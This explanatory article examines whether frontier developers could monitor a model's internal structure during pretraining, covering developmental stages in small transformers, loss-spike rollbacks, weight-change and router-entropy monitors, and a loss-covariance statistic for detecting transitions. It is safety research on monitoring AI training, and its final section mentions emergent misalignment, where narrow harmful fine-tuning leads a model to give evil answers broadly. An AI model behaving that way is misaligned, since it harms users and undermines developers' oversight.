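# Could frontier AI developers routinely monitor internal structure during pretraining?

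## Pretraining runs, developmental stages and what monitoring would mean

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training a large language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Later phases turn the model into an assistant or an agent, but most of its knowledge and general ability comes from pretraining. Developers follow a run mainly through its loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicts, and through tests of what the model can do. A small research field has been developing statistics that mark when a network reorganises internally, and computing these during training is called structural monitoring. So far researchers have done it mostly on very small models. It is an open question whether frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, could do it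 routinely. The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on whether the science is sound.

### How a frontier run works

At each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the loss, the average of −log *p* over the batch, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A backward computation then yields the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, and an optimiser uses it to adjust all the parameters slightly. One forward and one backward computation make up a gradient pass, which takes roughly three times as much compute as the forward computation alone.

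A hypothetical pretraining run of realistic size might process 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million, which takes a million steps. If the run lasted 80 days, each step would take about seven seconds. It would use thousands or tens of thousands of chips the whole time. Real runs last from weeks to months.

The system periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that the run can restart after a failure. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), a non-profit that develops open language models, saves one at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 of them for a single 16-layer model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). In the imaginary run above, a 1,000-step schedule would mean a checkpoint about every two hours. Checkpoints are the natural thing to measure because anyone who has them can study the model's history without interfering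 with the run.

No single chip can hold a frontier model. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, gradients and the optimiser's own records multiply that several times, and a chip has at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore shard the run, which means splitting the data, the parameters or the layers across chips. They usually combine several methods:

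- Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips acting together, a full copy of the model and its own slice of the batch. The copies average their gradients at every step and so stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices inside a layer into pieces, and several chips each do part of the same multiplication. They have to exchange partial results within every layer, so they need very fast links.
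- Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line.
- Fully Sharded Data Parallelism (FSDP) keeps the division of the batch but has each chip store only a slice of the parameters. The chip gathers the rest of a layer when it needs it and then discards it.

Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Most of the parameters are not used for any given token. A small sample of text may barely use some experts, so a statistic computed on that sample would describe only part of the model.

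Sharding makes some simple measurements harder. A researcher with a small model can read every weight, or add a little noise to all of them, in a line or two of code. On a sharded model, the same operation has to go through the training system's pattern of communication between chips, which engineers have tuned specifically for training.

### Three ways of watching a run

Developers already do fault monitoring, watching for loss spikes, abnormal gradients and failing hardware, because a run that breaks unnoticed wastes a great deal of money. They also run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and use the results to decide on safeguards. Structural monitoring instead examines the model's internals or the shape of its loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters).

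Suppose that, over a few hundred training steps, a model acquires the internal machinery for copying patterns from earlier in a text. Fault monitoring would not flag this, because nothing has gone wrong. A capability evaluation would detect the new skill if someone had written a test for it. A structural statistic could in principle change at the right moment even if no one knew beforehand what to test for, but someone would still have to find out what the model had acquired.

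### Five stages in a small model

A stage boundary, or transition, is usually a point in training at which the model's internal organisation changes over a short stretch of steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. At successive checkpoints they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the model's complexity, and placed a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off. Their boundaries are therefore pauses between changes, whereas most writers use "transition" for the change itself. They then looked for what had happened in each stage.

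| Stage | Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens; use of position in the text |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them in-context learning |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found |

The heads in stages 3 and 4 are attention heads, components that let the model draw on earlier positions in the text. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. If the text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, an induction head in the next layer uses those records to locate the "cat" that followed the earlier "the", and raises the probability that "cat" comes next. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which the model uses earlier parts of a text to improve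 its predictions about the rest.

Some of this development does not show in the loss curve, and some does not at first show in behaviour either. During stage 2, the heads that later make up the induction circuit began to work together before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This is the most encouraging detail in the study for anyone who wants early warning.

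Stage 5 is less encouraging. It takes up two thirds of training, and Hoogland and colleagues found no content in it, though they did not claim to have caught everything. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model with a finer statistic that relates each attention head to the prediction of particular tokens. They found a structure that the earlier work had missed and that seems to count blank spaces. It starts to form in stages 2 and 3, and on their two-dimensional map of the model, how it attaches to the rest is still changing during stage 5. Such maps distort distances, so this is only a hint that stage 5 may not be empty.

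It is unclear how far these findings carry over to bigger models. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated training from different random starting points, but they explicitly did not claim that the stages are universal. Wang and colleagues named the small size of their model as their main limitation. The best evidence from models of other sizes is for induction heads. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw every one with more than one layer change abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The benefit from in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. If that window held in the hypothetical frontier run, the change would fall between steps 250 and 500, before the first checkpoint on a 1,000-step schedule and with more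 than 99.9% of training still to come.

For the rest of training the evidence is mixed. Published checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families of open models have let researchers follow internal structure through pretraining, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites one study that identifies warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. These phases are much broader than the short, interpretable stages of the two-layer model. Some sharp changes do seem to occur. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports an experiment with small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Classifiers for moral and sentiment distinctions that depend on a single word went from chance to their plateau within one 1,000-step interval. Those for syntax, and for moral distinctions spread over several words, improved gradually in the same run.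 These classifiers show that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and sampling every 1,000 steps is too coarse to show how abrupt the jump was. In the experiments of *Convergent Evolution* (2026), representations of numbers grew smoothly from the start of language pretraining.

The developer's own training schedule may also account for some of what a monitor picks up. In the comparisons of Ai2's checkpoints, the structure of the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) gave a weaker signal during general pretraining than in the short second stage, when the developers lower the learning rate (the size of each update) to zero. The structure settled as the rate fell.

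Developmental stages are best established in small models. In large models, there is good evidence for one early transition and scattered evidence for others, and nobody has produced a list of stages for a frontier run.

### Why safety researchers want it

Two networks can reach the same loss and still compute their answers differently, and the difference may appear only on inputs unlike the training data, so standard tests can miss it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance of safety, and that researchers need to understand how data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour in new situations.

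Hoogland and colleagues have a toy case that shows the worry well. Alongside the language model they trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its input. During the third and fourth stages of that run, performance on typical inputs kept improving while performance on unusually large inputs got worse. At the same time many weights in one kind of layer collapsed to zero. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss would have seen steady progress. (A developer who had thought to test large inputs would have caught it, of course, and defenders of evaluation can fairly point that out.)

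Developmental interpretability, a research programme that grew out of such concerns, studies how structure forms during training, whereas most interpretability research studies finished models. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) gives the programme's aim as building tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the programme more fully, in a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, researchers would detect that a structural change has happened, trace it to a subset of the weights and place it among the model's other structures. This would "tell evaluation pipelines or mechanistic interpretability tools when and where to look", and so reduce the resources safety work needs. In the ambitious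 version, developers would intervene to stop dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or "abort training when we detect these transitions". Kendiukhov compares studying only the finished model to an autopsy, which explains a death too late to prevent it.

Sudden changes get more attention than gradual ones because they are harder to handle. Anyone running periodic tests can extrapolate from the results to see where a slowly growing capability is heading, but this fails at a transition.

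The proposers also listed ways in which the programme could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most of the important structure forming gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole model again every time. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the final model. The smooth growth of number representations is weak evidence for the first possibility, which would be a serious problem for monitoring because a detector of sudden changes would miss dangers that develop gradually.

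Two broader objections are that safety may not require such understanding and that it may be unattainable. The first is that AI has reached its present state with almost no theory of internal structure, so trial and error may be enough for safety too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers first developed the steam engine by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed it to extreme pressures and people died. The analogy supports having a theory, but it gives no particular reason to think that today's structural statistics are the beginnings of one. The second objection is that large networks may be too complicated to understand to the degree safety requires, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant is quite plausible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, also leaves open whether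 current methods suit the failures that matter most. The field is also small, with 10 to 50 full-time staff according to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*.

### Four questions about feasibility

"Feasible" runs together several things, and a method can succeed on one count and fail badly on another.

- What does it cost? The cost includes computation, measured against the run itself, and any delay to training. Some statistics need only the losses on a probe set, a fixed collection of text. Others need a great many gradient passes for every checkpoint.
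- Does it run on the existing system? A method that assumes one machine with access to every weight may need substantial re-engineering before it works on a model sharded over thousands of chips, or it may need a separate cluster that loads saved checkpoints.
- Does the signal mean anything? A curve can bend because the model has reorganised, because the learning rate changed, or because the estimate is noisy. Even a real transition may be of no interest to anyone concerned with safety.
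- Could anyone act on it? Somebody has to receive the result, understand it and have the authority to do something, while the run continues at enormous daily expense. At seven seconds a step, an analysis that takes a week arrives more than 80,000 steps after the event.

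## The monitors developers already run to catch failing training runs

The checks developers already use to catch failing runs set a practical standard for structural monitors. They use almost no compute compared with the run and do not slow it down, and the response to a detected fault is obvious, usually returning to an earlier checkpoint. Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from teams that publish their training records. The companies with the largest models disclose much less.

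### Spikes and rollbacks

Engineers watch most closely for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a loss that otherwise falls smoothly. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones persist. The developers of Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, report in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that wide spikes can lower benchmark results almost to the level of random guessing.

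Developers have long had a standard remedy for spikes. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the engineers who trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, saw roughly 20 spikes. They recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the batch that had triggered it. The engineers behind another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting. *ZClip* (2025) cites a 65-billion-parameter run that took an extra 30 days because of spikes. The Ling team's system automatically skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the data back into later batches. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate.

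The fullest public record is from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens. In the report on its previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), the team lists the three signals it follows: loss spikes, the gradient norm and the parameter norm. A norm here measures the overall size of a set of numbers and is the square root of the sum of their squares.

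To count spikes consistently, the team scores each step by

*z* = (loss − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where *m* is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run and MAD is the median distance of the losses from *m*. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A step with *z* above 5 counts as a spike.

The live monitor on the largest model is cruder. Every 30 minutes it checks the last 35 minutes of losses. If ten steps in a row all exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, the run restarts from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. Looser thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 over five steps trigger only a notification. The run saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a restart loses little progress.

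These thresholds are absolute loss values, so the K2 team warns that engineers must retune them whenever the normal range of the loss moves. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the run's first phase. After the team changed the mix of training data, it averaged 1.10 at the start of the second phase and 0.98 at the end. A notification threshold that suited the first phase would have gone off constantly in the second, even with nothing wrong. Any monitor that runs for months, including a structural one, will have this problem.

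The run needed 40 rollbacks to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, and 35 of them followed a spike. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, nearly 1% of pretraining. Some recoveries still depended on people. Around step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked repeatedly in nearly the same place, until a rollback to step 196,000 ended the loop. A little later, it resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times before engineers went further back. The team deliberately left this loop in place, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that an engineer should look at the checkpoint and decide how far to rewind.

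Some large training runs have been stable. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 reported no rollbacks, and that those of Kimi K2 reported none of these spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens after they changed the optimiser to limit attention scores. Developers with runs this stable have less reason to invest in better fault detection, so a structural monitor would have less existing infrastructure to share.

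### Why the usual curves come late

The K2 team tested whether the gradient norm predicts spikes. Each standard deviation of increase in the norm (on a log scale) during the last ten steps nearly doubles the odds that a spike is about to begin. Looking 11 to 100 steps back added no measurable predictive power. The team does not count the ten-step signal as a warning because it suspects the signal may be part of the spike itself.

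Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei, explain why slower faults also stay hidden. A large network has far more parameters than it needs for any one prediction, so an error can build up in directions that hardly affect the output. The loss rises only once the model comes to rely on those directions. Gradients vary so much from batch to batch that they hide a small systematic error. The norm of the weights changes little because most of it still comes from their random initial values.

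*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025), which proposes another early indicator, points out that a rising norm can mean either healthy learning or approaching failure. Greater sensitivity would not remove this ambiguity.

A model's abilities can change without a visible change in the loss. After pretraining its 3.7-billion-parameter model, the K2 team continued training it on more carefully chosen data. At one checkpoint during this stage, the model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on a knowledge benchmark and about 15 on a school mathematics benchmark. The loss showed no spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. The cause is unknown, but the episode is good evidence that a model can change internally while its loss curve stays smooth.

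### Measuring the change in the weights

Engineers would like to monitor the attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, because logits that grow out of control are a known symptom of instability. Most large models compute attention with FlashAttention, a routine that does the whole calculation in the chip's fast memory and never writes out the full table of scores. To read the largest score, engineers would have to rewrite the kernel (the low-level program that runs on the chip) or compute attention a second time. Huang and colleagues regard both as unacceptable in a large run, so they limit runtime monitors to quantities that need "no kernel modification or activation recomputation".

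Taken literally, the rule keeps most structural statistics out of the live run, because they need extra passes through the model. Huang and colleagues also consider curvature too compute-intensive for routine online checks. The rule does not exclude measurements on saved checkpoints.

The weights satisfy the rule because they are already in memory. Huang and colleagues subtract an earlier snapshot of a weight matrix from the current one, which removes the influence of the starting values, and study the difference, Δ*W*. They designed this method to catch rounding errors in FlashAttention's backward computation. Chips use low-precision numbers to save time and memory, and the resulting rounding errors can lean consistently in one direction. Over *n* samples, a consistent error grows in proportion to *n*, while random errors grow only with the square root of *n*. After 10,000 samples, the first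 has grown 10,000-fold and the second 100-fold. The consistent errors should therefore concentrate the weight change in a few directions.

The singular values of a matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of independent directions. Huang and colleagues turn them into shares and then into an entropy:

*p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²,  *S* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

*S* is roughly the number of directions in use. Four equal singular values give *S* = 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, *S* falls to about 1.2. A fall in *S* relative to a healthy run is the warning sign.

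They also found a more sensitive version, which applies the same entropy to the change in *W*q*W*kᵀ, the product of the query and key weight matrices. Attention scores depend on the two matrices only through this product, and an error can be more visible in it than in either matrix alone. The main part of the change is Δ*W*q*W*kᵀ + *W*qΔ*W*kᵀ.

Researchers trained a model with crude rounding forced into FlashAttention's backward computation and compared it with a healthy run. The loss diverged near step 22,000. The entropy of the weight change had collapsed by about step 13,000, roughly 9,000 steps earlier, and the entropy of the product had collapsed by about step 5,000, roughly 17,000 steps earlier. At seven seconds a step, those leads would be about 17 and 33 hours, although steps in a small experiment may not correspond to steps in a frontier run.

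Huang, Wang and colleagues later revised the paper as *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) and now claim shorter lead times. The revision describes a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, snapshots 500 steps apart, and three strengths of fault. At the most severe setting, every affected number is rounded down to a power of two, so 1.9 becomes 1.

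| Strength of fault | Step measured | Entropy of weight change, below healthy run | Entropy of product change, below healthy run | Loss turns upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 15,000 | about 13% | about 13% | about 19,000 |
| Medium | 35,000 | 16.6% | 25.8% | about 36,000 |
| Mild | 35,000 | 3.5% | 9.9% | no upturn marked |

The severe case is the most persuasive. At step 15,000, about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, everything a developer normally checks still looked healthy. The loss and gradient norm were falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was improving. The size of the weight change was 104% of the healthy value, so monitoring size alone would not have revealed a problem. The 4,000-step gap is the safer figure to rely on.

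The mild case is harder to interpret because the signal moved but there was no marked failure to predict. It might have been a very early warning or a false alarm. The signal also shrinks as the fault gets milder, and rounding errors in real training are far smaller than any of these faults.

Developers have enough compute to run this calculation routinely. In a model with a hidden size of 6,144 and attention heads of size 128, the product is a 6,144-by-6,144 matrix, but Huang and colleagues show how to find all its non-zero singular values from a core of at most 256 by 256. On one Huawei chip, the reduced calculation took 124 milliseconds at the largest size they timed, compared with 3.6 seconds for the full one. At that rate, 3,000 attention heads would take about six minutes on a single chip. These timings exclude collecting matrices that a sharded run splits across many chips. A team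 that saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, as the K2 team does, already has two snapshots 500 steps apart and could do the calculation without touching the live run.

### Watching the router

Huang and colleagues built a second monitor for the router in mixture-of-experts models. To choose experts for a token, the router scores each one and converts the scores into probabilities. The monitor is the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over tokens. With 128 experts, its maximum is log 128, about 4.85, when the router gives every expert equal probability, and it approaches zero when one expert gets nearly all the probability. Since the router already computes these scores, the monitor needs no extra passes and no communication between chips.

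The developers of LongCat-Flash have followed training with a simpler measure than entropy, the similarity between different experts' weights in the router. The June version of the paper recommended both measures, but entropy replaced similarity in the revision. The revision explains that similarity is a poor guide because adding the same vector to every expert's weights makes them more similar without changing any routing decision. Among published models, Huang and colleagues found router similarity near 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, although entropy was 94.4% of the maximum in both.

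Huang and colleagues tested the monitor by changing the learning rate and batch size. Without the usual extra loss term that encourages even use of experts, higher learning rates made entropy fall earlier and further. With it, entropy dropped and then recovered in several runs, but stayed low at the highest learning rate. These results show that entropy responds to bad settings, but they are weaker evidence that it gives early warning. Huang and colleagues report no lead time in steps, and the temporary dips would have set off an alarm in runs that later recovered.

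The two monitors respond to different faults. At step 15,000 of the severe rounding run, router entropy was within 0.6% of its healthy value, while product entropy was about 13% below its own. This difference helps an engineer work out what to fix, which a jump in the loss does not. Many structural statistics are single numbers for the whole model and would not help in this way.

### The need for a healthy run

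All of these results rest on a comparison with a run already known to be healthy. Healthy weight changes can also be concentrated in a few directions, so no fixed value of *S* indicates a fault. Router entropy varies just as much. In one DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, it averages 49% of the maximum and falls sharply in the deepest layers. Huang and colleagues cannot tell whether this is a stable feature of the design or a fault.

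A developer training its largest model has no healthy run of the same model to compare it with, but smaller models might serve as a reference. The K2 team trained four models of very different sizes on the same 22 trillion tokens, scaled the training settings together, and found that the loss curves nearly coincided once each was divided by its final value. That is encouraging, but whether the entropy of weight changes behaves as regularly across sizes is untested. The formulas would also need adapting. In the K2 team's largest model, as in many others, several query heads share one key head, and Huang and colleagues say that their algebra must be worked out again for such designs.

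The faults Huang and colleagues injected also differ from the spikes the K2 team recorded. Rounding errors accumulate over thousands of steps, whereas half the spikes in the first phase of the K2 run lasted four steps or fewer. Comparing snapshots 500 steps apart may be a poor way to detect such brief events. It is better suited to slower changes, such as stage boundaries, which take hundreds or thousands of steps in small models. But Huang and colleagues derived their statistic from the known mechanism of their fault, and someone looking for an unknown new structure has no mechanism to start from.

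### Commercial tracking tools

Frontier companies want a more detailed view of training than a loss curve provides. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy Neptune, which makes software that records and displays measurements from training runs. OpenAI described the purpose as "gaining deeper insight into how frontier models learn", and said that Neptune had already worked with it on tools to compare thousands of runs, analyse metrics across layers and find problems. According to TechInformed, OpenAI was already using the software to monitor its GPT-scale runs, and the platform logs thousands of metrics for individual layers. The price was under $400 million in stock, according to a report in The Information cited by Verdict, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

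The purchase shows that per-layer measurement is ordinary practice at one frontier developer, and that a new curve could be added to its existing monitoring tools. It does not show whether any of those thousands of metrics track internal reorganisation, as opposed to norms and other signs of numerical health. Other developers could not simply adopt the same product, because Neptune planned to close its hosted service after a transition period ending on 4 March 2026, according to Ultralytics' *Experiment Tracking with Neptune*.

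## Detecting transitions from the losses on a fixed set of examples

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a statistic for detecting boundaries between training stages. It is among the least compute-intensive monitors for this purpose, assumes no particular mechanism, and needs only the model's losses on a fixed set of examples. The statistic, called the two-datapoint reduced density matrix (2RDM), describes how the losses on pairs of examples move together during training. It is named after an object that quantum chemists use to describe how pairs of electrons behave together.

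### Computing the matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a probe set of *n* examples and keep the same ones throughout the run.
2. At regular intervals, run the current model on all of them and record the loss ℓᵢ on each example separately.
3. Keep the most recent *W* records. When a new record arrives, drop the oldest.
4. For every pair of examples, compute the covariance of their losses over this window: *C*ᵢⱼ = mean(ℓᵢℓⱼ) − mean(ℓᵢ) × mean(ℓⱼ). It is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together, negative if one rises when the other falls, and zero if they move independently.
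5. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the matrix *C*. Each one measures the size of a separate pattern of fluctuation, and its eigenvector lists how much each example takes part in that pattern.

Two summary numbers come from the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is their variance:

SHC = (1/*n*) Σ λᵢ² − ((1/*n*) Σ λᵢ)².

It is large when one pattern dwarfs the rest, and Hennick and Corlouer intend it as the early warning. The participation ratio is

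PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

This is roughly the number of patterns that matter, and it is meant to show how many directions a reorganisation involves.

Sharding causes little trouble for this method because the training system already runs the model forward at every step. The 2RDM needs only some extra forward passes, with the losses saved before the system averages them. A fixed probe set also avoids the jumps in training loss that a new mix of data can cause.

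Hennick and Corlouer define a second version for the first few steps of training, before the sliding window has filled. It adds a little random noise to the parameters, records the losses, and repeats this many times to estimate the covariance. This brings back the problem of perturbing every weight of a sharded model, so the sliding window is more practical.

### A case with three examples

Suppose the probe set has three examples, A, B and C, and the window holds four records. The losses fluctuate independently in the first case and move together in the second.

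| Record | Independent: A, B, C | Together: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |

Each example has an average loss of 2.0 and a variance of 0.01 in both cases, so you can't tell the cases apart by looking at one example at a time. The covariances between examples are all zero in the first case and all 0.01 in the second. The table below adds an intermediate case, in which A and B move together and C does not move with them.

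| Behaviour | Eigenvalues | SHC | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B together, C independent | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.00007 | 1.8 |
| All together | 0.03, 0, 0 | 0.0002 | 1 |

In the intermediate case the top eigenvector gives equal weight to A and B and none to C. With a real probe set, a researcher could read the examples with the largest weights and guess what the model is learning. Hennick and Corlouer regard this as a main attraction of the method, and it would be an advantage over a curve that shows only that something has changed.

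The matrix also picks up trade-offs between examples, which partly cancel out in the average loss. If C's loss fell whenever A's and B's rose, the eigenvalues would still be 0.03, 0 and 0, but the average loss would move only a third as much. The small regression model showed a similar trade-off when it improved on typical inputs while getting worse on large ones.

If *m* is the average eigenvalue, then SHC = *m*² × (*n*/PR − 1). So the spectral heat capacity can rise because the fluctuations have become more coordinated, which lowers PR, or because they have become bigger, which raises *m*. Doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies SHC by 16 and leaves PR unchanged. A higher learning rate could enlarge the fluctuations without any reorganisation, and a falling one could shrink the signal from a real transition. A developer would need to plot SHC and PR alongside the learning rate.

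The length of the window also matters. A matrix computed from *W* records has at most *W* − 1 eigenvalues above zero, however many examples it covers. Chance also makes unrelated losses appear to move together. If 1,000 losses fluctuate independently with equal variance, 100 records will still give a largest eigenvalue about 17 times that variance. More records reduce this effect, but a longer window makes separate events harder to distinguish. Ten checkpoints saved 250 steps apart span 2,250 steps, which is longer than the whole third stage of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model. Measuring the losses during the run, every ten steps or so, would show the timing of changes much more precisely than measuring them at saved checkpoints.

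### Why the losses might move together before they fall

Hennick and Corlouer argue that the losses can give early warning of a new ability. Memorising one example helps with that example alone, whereas a new ability, such as copying patterns from earlier in a text, affects many examples at once. To gain it, the optimiser has to travel a long way along a direction in parameter space that improves all of them, and that direction has to exist before the optimiser can exploit it. They argue that the optimiser moves along this direction for a while without getting far enough for the ability to work, and that the affected losses fluctuate together during this period although their average has barely dropped.

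The same reasoning justifies using ordinary training steps instead of random noise. Parameters that support a finished skill have mostly settled, so these steps mainly sample the directions involved in what the model is currently learning.

The argument holds only if the optimiser moves around for a while before it settles. If it settles in fewer steps than the interval between two records, the warning and the transition will appear at the same time.

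### Critical slowing down

The formal part of the argument uses an analogy to phase transitions in physics, which are changes of state such as boiling. Physicists classify them by the free energy, which balances a system's energy against the number of arrangements available to it. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the first derivative of the free energy jumps. In a second-order transition, such as a heated magnet gradually losing its magnetism, the first derivative is continuous and the second one jumps. For a neural network, the loss corresponds to the energy, and the volume of nearby parameters with similar loss corresponds to the number of arrangements. The analogy is loose because a network in training is not in thermal equilibrium.

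The two types give very different amounts of warning. A simple model is a ball in a valley whose height at position *x* is *F*(*x*). The ball always rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Near the bottom, a small displacement shrinks as e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the curvature of the valley floor and *t* is time, so the ball takes a time of about 1/*k* to recover from a push. If small random pushes keep arriving, the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/*k*.

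Now let *F*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 + *kx*²/2, and let *k* fall slowly towards zero. The valley floor flattens, and when *k* passes zero the valley splits into two, which is a second-order transition. As *k* goes from 1 to 0.01, recovery becomes about 100 times slower and the variance grows about 100-fold, before anything has visibly changed. This is called critical slowing down. Successive measurements also become more alike, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next.

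Scientists look for these signs in many kinds of system. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) reports that they are expected before many classes of tipping point, and are similar enough across systems that researchers can train neural networks to recognise them. They are less useful for predicting when a transition will come. *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation lack practical thresholds for judging that a change is imminent.

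Hennick and Corlouer say they prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions because the landscape flattens in some direction beforehand. As it flattens, the model drifts further along that direction, the losses that depend on it vary more, and one eigenvalue grows.

### Abrupt transitions

A first-order transition can happen without any flattening. Take *F*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *hx*, which has one valley near *x* = −1 and another near *x* = 1. The valleys are equally deep at *h* = 0, and raising *h* further makes the right-hand one deeper. But the left-hand valley still has a curvature of 2 at *h* = 0, so a ball sitting there still recovers quickly from small pushes. A strong enough push can then carry it over the ridge without any warning in its earlier movement.

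However, if the pushes are too weak to carry the ball over, it stays in the left-hand valley until that valley disappears, at *h* ≈ 0.385. The valley floor flattens before then, and the ball slows down. So whether an abrupt transition gives warning depends on the amount of noise as well as the landscape.

Some theory suggests that large networks undergo first-order transitions, the unfavourable kind. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the competition between prediction error and model complexity leads to a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more. Frontier models have many layers. In grokking, a standard example of a transition, a network suddenly starts to perform well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking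 in deep neural networks* finds that grokking in linear networks fits a first-order transition, in which energy barriers trap the network in a poor state until noise lets it escape.

Both results concern what happens as the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, varies. In a pretraining run, the penalty stays roughly constant while the weights change, so the transitions may not have the same order. Still, a proof about second-order transitions is of limited use if the transitions that matter turn out to be first-order.

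Besides their proof, Hennick and Corlouer suggest that some first-order transitions in training resemble finding a narrow river valley. The valley occupies a tiny part of parameter space, so the network may take a long time to enter it, but once it does, it follows the valley down. On their account, the losses on the fixed examples start to fluctuate together as the network turns into the valley, before the loss falls much. Monitoring these fluctuations would detect a transition as it begins, which is useful, but it would not give advance warning. Physicists can sometimes do something similar by detecting the first small seed of a new phase forming inside the old one.

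Eigenvectors may give an earlier sign than eigenvalues. Ngueuleweu (2026), in *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals*, argues that in systems approaching a critical transition, the eigenvectors rotate before variance and autocorrelation rise. The paper is about transitions in general, so it only suggests that the same might happen in neural networks. But the 2RDM already yields eigenvectors, so tracking their rotation would take almost no extra computation.

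### The four tests

Hennick and Corlouer tried the method in four settings:

- Deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They are too simple for practical use, but mathematicians understand their training well. They learn one direction of the data at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each drop.
- Grokking.
- The formation of induction heads.
- Emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes how further training on a narrowly harmful dataset can lead a language model to give stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects.

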